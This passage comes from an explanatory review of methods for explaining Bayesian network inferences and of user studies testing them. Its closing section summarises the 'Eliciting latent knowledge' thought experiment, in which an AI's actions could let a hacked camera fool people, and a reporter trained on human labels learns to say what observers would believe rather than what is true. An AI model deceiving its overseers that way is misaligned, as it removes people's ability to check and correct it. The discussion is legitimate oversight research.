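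A program can avoid the error by recalculating each weight as the user enters the findings. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) reports that a graphical display by David Madigan and colleagues does this. The weights then always add up, but they depend on the order in which the findings are entered.

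### Signs instead of numbers

Henrion and Druzdzel started from how people reason. They asked volunteers to think aloud about a scenario in which Harry begins sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold, or a cat may have set off an allergy. He then notices small paw prints, and later hears a small dog barking in the next room. Most people easily worked out, hardly using numbers, that the paw prints make a cold less likely and the barking makes it more likely again.

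Some of them traced the effect of each clue from one event to the next. Qualitative propagation automates this strategy:

1. Mark an arrow "+" if the parent makes the child more probable whatever the child's other parents are, and "−" if it makes the child less probable.
2. To follow a chain of influence, in either direction along the arrows, multiply the signs.
3. To pass between two causes of an observed effect, use "−" if one cause explains the other away, and "+" if they reinforce each other.

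The barking is evidence for a dog (+). A dog would help explain the paw prints, which makes a cat less likely (−). Without a cat, an allergy is less likely (+), so the sneezing needs another explanation and a cold becomes more likely (−). The two minus signs cancel, so the barking makes a cold more likely overall. With Henrion and Druzdzel's probabilities, it raises the probability of a cold from about 27% to about 45%.

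The breathless smoker is a simple case for the algorithm. Smoking raises the probability of cancer, and the other two findings are evidence for it, so all three get a plus. The pluses are correct, but they would be the same whether the probability of cancer were 2% or 95%.

Missing sizes matter more when the findings disagree. If the X-ray were negative instead of positive, the signs would be plus, minus and plus, and the reader could not tell whether the combined effect was positive or negative. The network's answer is 0.9%, slightly below the prior. The signs also make trivial and important effects look alike. High pollution gets a minus as evidence about smoking both when the doctor knows of a positive X-ray and when the doctor knows of a confirmed cancer. It lowers the probability of smoking by about 0.05 percentage points in the first case and 31 points in the second.

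The published version covers only variables with two values, in networks with at most one path between any two variables.

### Comparing scenarios

The other strategy, more common among the volunteers, was to imagine complete stories and compare them. In one story, Harry has a cold that makes him sneeze, and a dog left the paw prints. In another, a cat caused both the sneezing and the prints.

Henrion and Druzdzel's program builds such stories by listing the combinations of relevant unobserved events, with causes before effects. It sorts these scenarios into two lists, those that include the target and those that don't, and ranks each list by probability. It then leaves out the least probable scenarios, as long as together they make up less than 15% of their list's total probability, a limit that users can change.

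The breathless smoker has two unknowns, cancer and air quality, which give four scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Clean air; cancer, which causes the positive X-ray and breathlessness | 0.21 |
| Polluted air; cancer, which causes the positive X-ray and breathlessness | 0.04 |
| Clean air; no cancer, but a positive X-ray and breathlessness | 0.68 |
| Other scenarios without cancer | 0.07 |

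The program also explains why one scenario is more probable than another by listing the events whose probabilities differ between them by a factor of more than 1.2. The third scenario is more probable than the first because only 3% of smokers in clean air have cancer. A positive X-ray (probability 0.90 with cancer and 0.20 without) and breathlessness (0.65 with and 0.30 without) favour the first scenario.

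This is a good explanation of 24.4%. It includes the base rate, which people tend to neglect, and its comparison uses the same ratios that determine the weights of the X-ray and breathlessness. The word "causes" is less exact, because it suggests that the cancer is responsible for the breathlessness, but 30% of people without cancer are breathless too. Up to 46% of breathless cancer patients might have been breathless without the cancer.

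The method is harder to use on larger networks because the number of possible scenarios doubles with every relevant two-valued unknown. Henrion and Druzdzel say that in many real cases, two to four scenarios account for most of the probability. When the probability is spread over more scenarios, the program has to print a long list to stay within its 15% limit. Probability may also be the wrong basis for shortening the list. Henrion and Druzdzel suggest that it may be better to list an unlikely scenario in which the patient dies ahead of a more likely but harmless one.

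### Turning the network into an argument

Lawyers and judges are more used to arguments than to probability tables. Timmer and colleagues therefore convert a network into a support graph, which shows what could count for or against a chosen target. The algorithm works backwards from the target:

1. Add the target's parents, its children and its children's other parents as possible supporters.
2. Repeat this for each supporter, without returning to a variable already on that branch.
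3. After moving to a child, do not move on to the child's other parents.
4. Once the findings are known, remove every branch that doesn't start from one of them, and anything that lies behind an observed variable.

The third rule prevents a program from treating the existence of a twin as evidence of guilt. A program would make this mistake if it chained two steps, that a twin makes a DNA match more likely and that a match makes guilt more likely. The support graph instead connects the twin directly to the crime, and the probabilities then show that the twin counts against guilt once there is a match.

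In the lung-cancer network's support graph for cancer, the other four variables are all supporters. The program removes air quality because nobody has observed it. This leaves one argument, whose premises are smoking, the X-ray and breathlessness.

Whether that argument is for or against cancer depends on how the program measures strength. The likelihood ratio measures how much the findings change the belief, and it gives the conclusion "cancer" with a strength of 27.4, because the findings are 27.4 times more probable with cancer than without it. The posterior odds measure the resulting belief, a 24.4% probability of cancer, so they give the conclusion "no cancer" with a strength of 3.1. A judge who saw only one of these results could easily misunderstand the case.

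The same reversal occurs in a court case that Timmer and colleagues analyse, in which a car skidded and crashed. The passenger blamed the driver for speeding, and the driver blamed the drunk passenger for pulling the handbrake. The likelihood ratio of the evidence is 1.25, which slightly supports the claim that the driver lost control, but the posterior odds are nearly 80,000 to 1 that the driver did not.

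Each argument combines everything that bears on its conclusion, including the evidence against it. Timmer and colleagues interpret the conclusion as holding "because or despite" the premises. This matches how the network combines evidence, but the reader can't see how much each premise contributed, or even whether it counts for or against the conclusion. For example, an argument that a smoker with a negative X-ray has no cancer would include smoking as a premise.

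When only one path connects any two variables, the support graph has exactly as many nodes as the network. When the network has many loops, a variable can appear in the support graph more than once, and the upper limit for n variables is n × 2ⁿ nodes. Support graphs for sparse networks are usually far smaller than that.

### Stories for a court

Jurors often think in stories, and Vlek, Prakken and colleagues have tried to produce stories from Bayesian networks. In *Extracting Scenarios from a Bayesian Network as Explanations for Legal Evidence* (2014), they took the most probable combination of values for the variables of interest and built a coherent scenario around it. *A method for explaining Bayesian networks for legal evidence with scenarios* (2016) presents their later method, which requires the modeller to build the network from stories.

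Each story has its own variable, called the scenario node, with arrows to all the story's events. If the scenario is true, every event in it is certain. The modeller labels the arrows between events as causal or merely temporal. The program writes the text by following these arrows from the earliest events onward, using "therefore" for causal links and "then" for temporal ones.

In an invented example, Mark has died. In one scenario, Jane stabbed him in a fight, and in the other, she dropped her knife and he fell on it. Both scenarios start with a probability of 0.001, and the evidence raises the first to 0.97 and the second to 0.01. The report also lists evidential gaps, which are improbable steps that no evidence supports. The second scenario has two, since Mark was unlikely to fall on the knife and unlikely to die from it if he did.

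The program measures how strongly the evidence supports a scenario by dividing the scenario's posterior probability by its prior. It labels a ratio of up to 10 "weak", up to 100 "moderate" and up to 1,000 "strong". Smoking, the X-ray and breathlessness are each weak evidence for cancer, with ratios between 2 and 4.3, but together they are moderate evidence, with a ratio of 21.

The lung-cancer network has no scenario nodes, but the same writing rules would turn its first causal arrow into "The patient smokes. Therefore, the patient has lung cancer." The second sentence makes cancer sound like an established fact, or at least a natural consequence of smoking, although only 3.2% of smokers in the network have cancer. The check for implausible links would miss this because it flags only links with a probability of 1% or less.

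Relying on a single story is especially risky in court. Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks* that considering the evidence under several scenarios is a way to avoid tunnel vision. For the smoker, that would mean printing the false-alarm story beside the cancer story, as Henrion and Druzdzel's program does.

### Three levels of detail for clinicians

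Doctors in an emergency department have little time to compare stories. Kyrimi and colleagues designed an explanation that starts with a short list and adds detail only for doctors who want it.

The first level lists the important findings. To measure a finding's impact, the program removes it, recalculates the target's probability, and measures how far the result is from the probability given all the evidence. It uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities and works for both continuous and discrete variables. The program also notes whether each finding moved the probability in the same direction as the evidence as a whole.

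The program adjusts its threshold for counting a finding as important. In the paper's worked example, it first looks for findings whose removal would undo at least half of the total change. If fewer than half of the findings qualify, it lowers the threshold and searches again.

For the breathless smoker, half of the change would bring the probability down from 24.4% to 12.8%.

| Finding removed | Probability of cancer without it | Hellinger distance | Listed? |
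|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray | 6.7% | 0.180 | Yes |
| Smoking | 10.3% | 0.134 | Yes |
| Breathlessness | 12.95% | 0.105 | No |

Two of the three findings qualify, so the program stops, and the doctor reads that the X-ray and smoking support the increased risk. Breathlessness misses the list by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Yet it nearly doubles the probability of cancer, and at a clinic that orders biopsies at 20%, it determines whether the patient gets one. Leaving out minor findings makes an explanation easier to read, but this rule can also leave out a finding that changes the decision.

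The second level shows which unobserved variables next to the target the evidence flows through, and the third shows how each important finding affected those variables. For the smoker, both levels are empty because all three findings connect directly to cancer. These levels matter more in the network that Kyrimi and colleagues built the method for, which predicts whether an injured patient's blood will fail to clot. In that network, the first level lists findings such as blood in the chest and a low consciousness score. The second shows that these findings changed the estimates of tissue injury and tissue oxygen supply.

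Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one finding at a time can miss the importance of findings that make each other redundant. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two sensors is triggered, and both are. The alarm remains certain when either sensor's reading is removed, so each reading has an impact of zero. Removing both would show that they matter, but the number of combinations doubles with each finding, so Kyrimi and colleagues remove findings one at a time to keep the method fast.

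They also look no further than the target's immediate neighbours for the second level. In a large network, important steps further back won't appear.

### Factor arguments

Support graphs merge the findings into one argument, while Kyrimi's lists treat them one by one. With factor arguments, Jaime Sevilla tries to use the probabilities to determine which findings belong together. He described an early version of the method in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, and he and his colleagues developed it further in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*.

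A factor argument is a route, or a set of joined routes, that leads from one or more findings through the probability tables to the target. Each table on the route changes the probabilities of the next variable. The effect of a step is

(the sum of the table's entries × the incoming changes) / (the sum of the table's entries),

calculated separately for each value of the next variable. The sums run over all the other variables in the table. An argument's strength is the logarithm of its effect on one value of the target, divided by its average effect on the other values. Positive strengths favour that value and negative ones count against it.

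Two arguments are independent if multiplying their separate effects gives the effect of both together. Suppose A and B are fair coins, and C is true only if both land heads. Heads on A alone multiplies the odds of C by 3, and so does heads on B. If the two arguments were independent, both heads together would multiply the odds by 9, but they make C certain. The program therefore has to present the two coins as a single argument.

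In practice, the method finds every route from a finding to the target and tries combinations of routes. It keeps a combination together only if splitting it would change its effect by more than a set amount. It then prints the resulting arguments in order of strength.

The breathless smoker gets three separate arguments:

| Finding | Strength of the factor argument | Wording | Exact weight of evidence |
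|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray | 1.50 | "strongly" | 1.50 |
| Breathlessness | 0.77 | "moderately" | 0.77 |
| Smoking | 0.48 | "weakly" | 1.03 |

The first two strengths are exact, but the strength for smoking is less than half of what it should be. The step formula uses only the cancer table, so it gives equal weight to smokers and non-smokers, and to clean and polluted air, even though only 30% of people in the network smoke and 90% live in clean air. This error moves smoking from second place to third. With the exact strength, the program would have described smoking as making cancer "strongly" more likely.

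Multiplying the three effects by the prior odds gives a 15.6% probability of cancer, not the network's 24.4%. A reader who combined the arguments as intended would conclude that the clinic should not order a biopsy, although the network's answer is above the threshold for one.

Sevilla and colleagues call the formula "purely heuristic" and measured its error on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables. The average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points. The ranking of the answers was much better, with a correlation of at least 0.92. The arguments generally overstated the strength of the evidence, though in the smoking example they understated it. On the Asia network, the early version had an average error of 7.8 points, compared with 17.2 for ignoring the findings and answering with the prior.

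The search is also slow because the number of routes can grow factorially with the number of variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of routes. Even when the program combined at most two routes at a time, Sevilla and colleagues recommended it only for networks of around 20 variables with a treewidth of 2. Limiting the combinations may also put some findings that belong together into separate arguments, though the program checks the final arguments in pairs.

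### Why this outcome and not another

In 2021, Koopman and Renooij proposed contrastive explanations for Bayesian networks, which explain why a network reached one outcome instead of another. Each explanation consists of two short lists: a sufficient reason, which is a set of findings that guarantees the actual outcome, and a smallest set of changes to the findings that would have produced the alternative. The algorithm finds both by searching a lattice of all the subsets of the findings, in which each subset is linked to those with one finding more or less. If a set guarantees the outcome, so does every larger set that contains it, so the algorithm can skip those larger sets.

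The network's most probable outcome for the breathless smoker is "no cancer". In the explanation of why it isn't cancer, the first list is empty because even the worst combination of these three findings gives cancer a probability of only 24.4%. There is no second list, because no change to the findings would make cancer the more probable outcome. The explanation is accurate but leaves out the twentyfold increase in risk.

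The clinic's decision to do a biopsy is better to explain. All three findings (breathlessness, smoking and a positive X-ray) are needed to guarantee a biopsy, and changing any one would prevent it. The probability of cancer would be 6.9% if the patient were not breathless, 2.8% if they were a non-smoker and 0.9% if the X-ray were negative. Breathlessness, which Kyrimi's program left out, is as necessary as the other two findings. But the explanation doesn't weight the findings, so it can't show that the X-ray is the strongest evidence.

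Three findings give eight subsets to search, but 20 give more than a million, and each subset may need checking against many possible values of the remaining findings.

### Accuracy, length and size

A faithful explanation correctly describes how the network reached its answer. None of these methods reproduces the steps of inference. Those steps depend on the algorithm and the order in which it eliminates variables, so a fairer test is whether an explanation describes each finding's effect correctly and leads the reader to the correct answer.

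| Method | Output for the breathless smoker | What it loses or distorts | What limits it in larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of evidence | 1.03, 1.50 and 0.77 | Nothing here, but separate weights fail when findings interact | One weight per finding, and an inference for each |
| Signs | Three pluses | The size of every effect | Loops, and findings that disagree |
| Scenarios | Three stories and a remainder | Some unlikely cases | Stories double with each unknown |
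| Support graph | One argument, for or against cancer | The effect of each finding | Up to n × 2ⁿ nodes |
| Legal scenarios | "Smokes, therefore has cancer" | How uncertain the causal link is | The modeller must write every story |
| Incremental explanation | X-ray and smoking | Breathlessness | Distant steps don't appear |
| Factor arguments | X-ray, breathlessness, smoking | Most of the effect of smoking | Routes can grow factorially |
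| Contrastive explanation | All three are needed for a biopsy | All the weights | Subsets double with each finding |

For this patient, the weights are the shortest complete explanation and the most accurate, so nothing more elaborate is needed. They lose that advantage when findings interact or when long chains of unobserved variables connect the findings to the target. For example, a list of weights would show that barking counts in favour of Harry's cold, but not how a dog's barking is connected to it.

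### Telling it in causal order

The explanations also differ in whether they go from cause to effect or from effect to cause. Henrion and Druzdzel note that people find it easier to reason from cause to effect, which is why their scenarios and those of Vlek and colleagues put causes first. A causal account of the smoker might read, "She smokes, which gave her cancer, and the cancer made her breathless and showed up on the X-ray."

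Much of the inference ran against the direction of the arrows. The X-ray and breathlessness are effects of cancer, and they supply 69% of the total weight of evidence. The story presents them as consequences of an assumed cancer, when they are the main reasons for suspecting one. It also makes smoking look like the basis of the conclusion, though smoking alone raises the probability of cancer only to 3.2%.

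Harry's case has the same problem, but more severely. The story "a dog left the paw prints, there is no cat, and a cold made Harry sneeze" is easy to follow but doesn't explain why the barking is relevant to the cold. Explaining that takes four steps, from barking to dog to cat to allergy to cold, two of which link rival causes of the same effect. These steps are faithful to the network's reasoning but tedious to read. The story is also less probable than it sounds. After the barking, Henrion and Druzdzel's program gives it a probability of 0.38, against 0.56 for a story in which Harry has no cold and a cat caused an allergy.

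Support graphs don't show causal order. Timmer and colleagues prove that Markov equivalent networks produce the same support graph, and they count this as an advantage because the direction of a single arrow can mislead. This suits an explanation of a probability, which doesn't depend on the direction of arrows that differ between equivalent networks. But a support graph wouldn't help a patient who wants to know whether smoking could have caused the disease, because smoking, the X-ray and breathlessness would all point to cancer in the same way.

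A program could print the causal account and the evidence separately. For the smoker, it might write: "Smoking can cause lung cancer, and lung cancer can cause breathlessness and a positive X-ray. The X-ray is the strongest evidence of cancer here, followed by smoking and then breathlessness. The patient still probably does not have cancer, because it is rare even among smokers and many people without it have positive X-rays." This is longer than either part alone, but it doesn't present a possible cause as an established one.

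## What happened when explanations were tested on users

An explanation can describe a network's reasoning accurately and still confuse its readers, so researchers have to test it on people. Few have done so. Babakov and colleagues knew of only two earlier published studies with human participants, and they had missed at least one.

### Three small studies

In 2020 Kyrimi and colleagues tested their three-level explanation on 16 experienced clinicians. Each clinician judged ten real trauma cases for signs of coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot. The clinicians then judged the same cases with the network's prediction and, for half of the cases, an explanation of the prediction.

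The explanations made no detectable difference to trust. On a seven-point scale, ratings with and without an explanation differed so little that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in five (p = 0.82). The clinicians also did not change what they planned to do next. Kyrimi and colleagues think this is because emergency departments follow much the same steps whatever the prediction.

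After seeing an explanation, clinicians rated the danger higher for patients who really had coagulopathy (p = 0.048), but not for the other patients. This is weak evidence that the explanations affected their judgments, since the p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the test was one of eight in the study.

Clinicians rated 65% of the explanations as clear. They liked the short list at the first level and found the third level too wordy. One asked why blood in the chest was "very important" at the first level but only "partially supporting" at the third. Kyrimi and colleagues also checked whether the explanations covered the factors that the clinicians had named. In 71% of responses, the explanation covered at least half of those factors. However, the scoring didn't penalize extra factors, so a longer list could raise the score but not lower it.

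Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, compared four methods on 20 people from different professions. Medical staff were hard to recruit during the pandemic, as Butz (2024), in *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks*, recalls, so the researchers used a murder case instead. Participants played a detective investigating the death of Mark, with the network that Vlek and colleagues had built for Jane, Mark and the knife. They saw the plain network and four explanations of it:

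- Vlek's scenarios;
- a tree of arguments, from Timmer's support graph;
- an earlier version of Kyrimi's three levels;
- a description of the most probable explanation in English sentences.

The plain network did surprisingly well. Eleven people said it gave them the most insight, compared with four for the scenarios and three for the English description. The scenarios left people with the fewest doubts, and 12 participants reached a conclusion from them with no doubts. Kyrimi's levels did worst, because 13 people could not draw a conclusion from them.

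This ranking does not compare the methods fairly. The network came from the paper that introduced the scenario method, while Kyrimi's levels were meant for doctors who already know what the variables mean. Participants often talked in terms of scenarios even when they were looking at other explanations. Butz and colleagues took this as a sign that people like to think that way, but a detective story would encourage anyone to do so. The survey's main limitation is that it recorded whether participants felt they understood, without testing whether they did.

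*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* also reports a 2024 test on people. Sevilla and colleagues recruited 25 computer scientists and engineers from their professional network and excluded four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Participants saw findings entered into the Asia network, along with three accounts of the result. The simplest account gave only the probabilities before and after the findings were entered.

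| Explanation | Easy to follow (1–5) | Helped understanding (1–5) | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before and after | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |
| Kyrimi's incremental explanation | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |

Participants clearly preferred factor arguments, though these were not detectably easier to follow than the bare probabilities. The statistical test somewhat overstates the evidence for this preference because it treats all 41 votes as independent, when 21 people cast them, up to two each. Some participants didn't understand why Kyrimi's method had left out some of the evidence, and some found the factor arguments too detailed.

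These ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the network. Factor arguments only approximate the network's probabilities, and participants who found one helpful could not notice the error in the approximation.

### Babakov's study: ratings from the general public

In 2025 Babakov and colleagues recruited 124 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The only requirement was at least a technical or community college education. Participants read an introduction to Bayesian networks and took a five-question quiz, partly about the lung-cancer network.

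The researchers rejected three submissions, two because the answers were meaningless and one because an AI had written it. Of the other 121 people, only 65% could pick out an example of a node. The right answer was "Patient lives in a polluted area", but 22 people chose the probability that a patient has lung cancer, confusing a variable with its probability, and 16 chose an arrow. When asked about the direction of causation, 102 people answered correctly, ten thought that breathlessness directly causes cancer, and seven thought that cancer directly causes smoking. In the same quiz, 15 people thought that an X-ray result could not affect other variables.

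Half of the participants had a perfect score on the quiz. Babakov and colleagues then removed eight people who finished in under 15 minutes and 25 who made more than one mistake on the quiz, leaving 88. The ratings therefore come from people who had already shown they understood the basics. The 25 with low scores might have found the explanation much harder, or might have needed it more.

Each participant saw one of two car-insurance cases with conflicting evidence. In one, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. These findings raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated this prediction before seeing any explanation, then rated two factor arguments for it.

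| Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|
| The prediction is clear. | The explanation of the reasoning is clear. |
| The prediction is well justified. | The explanation helps me understand how the updates influence the prediction. |
| An explanation is necessary. | The explanation increases my trust in the prediction. |

Most people agreed with all six statements. Even those who found the prediction clear on its own tended to want an explanation, and agreement was especially strong once they had one. But the two columns contain different statements, so the difference between their ratings doesn't measure improvement. Someone who agrees that an explanation "increases my trust" is reporting that their trust seems to have changed, which is less reliable than rating it both before and after the explanation.

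The study had no control group either. People who spend half an hour on a task may feel that they understand it better, whatever they read. To rule this out, the study needed to show some participants the same prediction twice, or a different text of the same length. Researchers have long known how to include a control group. *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* (2022), which dates from the early 1990s, describes an experiment on a network for anaesthesia in which one group received explanations and a control group used the same network without them.

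The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Several participants asked where the network's figures came from, and why "no damage" started as the most likely outcome when some damage seemed almost inevitable. Others wanted to know how much each fact had counted, or why the program had put medical costs in one argument and not in another.

Another complaint was that the words didn't match the numbers. In one argument, the anti-lock brakes and medical costs together "weakly" raised the likelihood of severe damage, while the diagram showed the probability more than quadrupling. Both were correct by the program's standards, because the word described one argument and the diagram showed the effect of all the findings. Babakov and colleagues suggest updating the diagram after each step. Participants also asked for a short summary that weighed the conflicting evidence, and for a way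 to change the findings and see the effect.

### Nyberg's study: questions with right and wrong answers

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, measured comprehension directly. This was a separate experiment that also had 124 participants from Prolific, not counting 55 others who dropped out, ran out of time or failed a tutorial. Participants earned 25p for every correct answer, on top of a fixed payment.

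The explanations start from how much each finding contributes, given everything else that is known:

contribution = P(target | all findings) − P(target | all findings except this one).

For example, the breathless smoker's X-ray contributes 17.7 percentage points, in whatever order the doctor enters the findings.

Nyberg and colleagues extended the idea to arrows. They compare how much a finding changes the target with and without the arrow. One of their test networks concerns Dermascare, an invented skin condition. Visiting a certain beach can cause it, and visitors often use a certain sunscreen. Learning that someone used the sunscreen raises the probability of Dermascare by 28 points. The route through the beach raises it by 32 points, and the direct arrow from sunscreen to Dermascare lowers it by 4.

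When findings interact, the explanation gives one finding's contribution without the others, describes what the others change, and then gives that finding's contribution with them included. For example, either Dermascare or a genetic mutation can cause peeling skin, so peeling is strong evidence of Dermascare until someone learns that the mutation is present.

Nyberg and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups of 30 to 32. One group read explanations, one saw coloured arrows and animations, one had both, and one had only the ordinary display of the network. All the groups answered the same 40 questions about two small networks. Each network had two versions, with different tables and different correct answers, to prevent people from guessing from common sense.

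All three kinds of explanation helped with questions about:

- how much a finding contributes;
- how findings with a common effect interact;
- which path carries a finding's influence.

The gains ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 marks per question, where a correct answer earned one mark. Each odds ratio below is the odds of a correct answer with an explanation divided by the odds without one.

| Question about | Words | Visuals | Both |
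|---|---|---|---|
| A finding's contribution | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| A common effect | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| A path | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

With an odds ratio of 13.5, if 40% of people would answer a question correctly without help, 90% would do so with the explanation. This is a very large effect, though it isn't 13.5 times as many correct answers.

Nyberg and colleagues found that users did better on questions about findings when given words and visuals together than when given visuals alone. They also report that the combination beat words alone on questions about paths, but this result is less certain because their appendix gives a p-value of 0.075 for that comparison. They found no other reliable advantage of the combination over either format alone.

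When participants had to reason beyond the explanation, no group with explanations did detectably better than the group without them. For example, one question asked how the probability of Dermascare would change if participants also learned that someone had eaten an ice cream sold mainly at the beach. The explanation covered the link from the beach to Dermascare, but participants had to work out for themselves that the ice cream was evidence of a visit to the beach. The study included only three such questions, so it could have missed a small benefit. Still, the effect was significantly smaller than on the ordinary path questions, which suggests a real difference. Nyberg and colleagues attribute this to the short training.

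This is the best designed of the five studies. The groups did not differ detectably on control questions that required no explanation, so the people who received explanations were not simply better at the task. But the large gains partly reflect reading ability, because participants asked how much a finding contributed could often find the answer in the explanation, sometimes in the same words. People tend to explain away too little when they reason unaided, and copying a correct answer from the screen doesn't show that they have learned to do better.

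The comparison group also had less to work with than people who use real software. The experiment was an online survey, so participants couldn't add or remove findings or look at the probability tables. In an ordinary program, someone who wanted to know what the mutation changed could remove it and compare the results. Explanations might therefore help less when the alternative is a working program.

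Nyberg and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand from templates, and the networks had only a few two-valued variables. They say their approach suits only small networks, because it describes every arrow on a path. Most of their participants had little or no experience with Bayesian networks, so the results may not apply to a pathologist who uses the same network every day.

### Liking, trust and comprehension

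The five studies measured different things, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

| Study | Liking or clarity | Trust | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrimi, 16 clinicians | 65% of explanations rated clear | No detected change | Not tested |
| Butz, 20 people | Plain network and scenarios preferred | Not measured | Perceived only |
| Sevilla, 21 people analysed | Factor arguments preferred | Not measured | Perceived only |
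| Babakov, 88 people analysed | Mostly rated clear | Most said it rose | Quiz before the explanation only |
| Nyberg, 124 people | Usability 57–60 out of 100, against 50 | Not measured | Better on three types of question |

In Kyrimi's study, most explanations were clear, but the clinicians' trust didn't change. They already agreed with most of the predictions, which left little room for trust to rise. Babakov's participants said their trust had increased, but they were judging an unfamiliar network and had no responsibility for a patient.

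Only Nyberg's study can relate liking to comprehension. People who had explanations gave the system higher usability scores, as did people who answered more questions correctly, although nobody had told them their marks. When Nyberg and colleagues accounted for the marks, they detected no separate effect of explanation type on the usability scores. Participants seem to have liked the explanations because they made the questions easier to answer.

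It is risky to judge an explanation by how much users like it instead of testing it. In Sevilla's study, the bare probabilities were almost as easy to follow as the factor arguments, probably because the probabilities explained so little.

### Could users spot a faulty network?

More trust is an improvement only if the network is reliable. A good explanation should also help users reject wrong answers, but none of the five studies tested whether explanations did this.

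Kyrimi's study could not test whether explanations help users notice the network's errors, because a group of clinicians had first removed every case that the network got wrong. In the remaining cases, anyone who moved closer to the network's prediction also moved closer to the truth. The higher ratings for patients with coagulopathy could mean that the explanations improved the clinicians' judgment, or that they made the clinicians more willing to follow the network, which would do harm whenever the network was wrong. Nyberg's questions all treated the network's answers as correct. Some of Babakov's participants objected to the starting probabilities, a doubt that could expose an error, but the researchers had not deliberately included one.

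A simple test would be to change one number. If someone building the lung-cancer network typed 0.02 instead of 0.20 for the X-ray's false-alarm rate, the breathless smoker's probability of cancer would jump from 24% to 76%. The factor argument for the X-ray would still use the word "strongly", because the program uses that word for a wide range of strengths. Kyrimi's first level would still list the X-ray and smoking and leave out breathlessness. But the X-ray's contribution in Nyberg's measure would rise from 18 points to 70. An experiment could test whether a doctor would take that rise as a sign of a typing error or as proof of cancer.

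## When the network's variables do not match human concepts

Every variable so far has had a name, because the person or language model that built the network chose the variables before filling in the tables. But a program can learn a network from raw data, adding latent (unobserved) variables wherever they improve its predictions. These variables have probability tables but no names. The transparency argument fails for such a network because it assumes that a person can read the network's parts.

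### Hidden variables that fit equally well

Suppose a hospital's data has only two columns, X-ray results and breathlessness. A program with no built-in concept of cancer could model the weak link between them with a hidden variable H. It might set H to 1 for 1.16% of patients and give those patients a 90% chance of a positive X-ray and a 65% chance of breathlessness, in which case H would represent cancer without being labeled as cancer.

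The program could also use an H that simply copies the X-ray result. H would then be 1 for 20.8% of patients, and the probability of breathlessness would be 31.8% when H is 1 and 30.1% when it is 0. Both networks give the same probability to every combination of X-ray result and breathlessness, so the program can't use more data of this kind to choose between them. But only the first H shows who has cancer, since the probability of cancer under the second is 5.0% when H is 1 and 0.15% when it is 0.

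*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when one model's hidden variable can always be translated into another's terms. It considers two models that make the same predictions about two parts of the data. In each model, the two parts are independent once the hidden variable is known. The first model's hidden variable can be computed from that of any such second model if and only if each part of the data alone determines the first model's hidden variable.

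The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition. Any chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once you know it, distant chunks provide no further information about each other. Cancer does not meet the condition in the hospital's data, because neither an X-ray nor breathlessness is enough to determine whether a patient has it. The proof works because a rival model may use one part of the data as its hidden variable, as the second H does. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, which is more useful because few real concepts meet the condition exactly.

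### The diamond in the vault

Even where a translation exists, someone has to find it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a program to do this. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It considers possible sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But a sequence might produce a reassuring video even though a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera.

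Their test case makes three assumptions:

1. The AI predicts the video by inference in a Bayesian network. It enters the video so far and the planned actions as findings, and computes posterior probabilities for everything else, including the rest of the video.
2. People think with a different Bayesian network. They watch the whole video, look at the actions, infer the values of their own variables and answer questions from those.
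3. A second program, the reporter, can read the AI's posterior probabilities and must answer questions in human terms. Its developers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

If the AI predicts a picture of a diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera, its posterior probabilities must reflect the tampering somewhere. An honest answer should therefore be possible, although the network may have no variable called "tampering" or "diamond in the vault".

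For example, the AI's network might have one variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. People have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". If the vault is a five-metre cube and the points are a centimetre apart, "in the vault" covers about 125 million machine variables. Treating the diamond as occupying exactly one point, the translation is

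P(diamond in the vault) = the sum of P(diamond at point p) over every point p in the vault.

A direct translator is a reporter that computes each human variable from the corresponding machine variables, then answers the question.

A human simulator ignores most of the machine variables. It takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. The two reporters give different answers when the video would fool a person:

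| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

### Why both reporters get the same score

The training cases resemble the first two rows because people can label those with confidence. Both reporters answer them all correctly, so they get the same score. If people occasionally mislabel a case, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

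Better labels solve only part of the problem. Developers could ask someone to stage a theft that would fool other people, then use that person's account of what happened as the correct answer. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could imitate an observer who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would pass the test but still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands.

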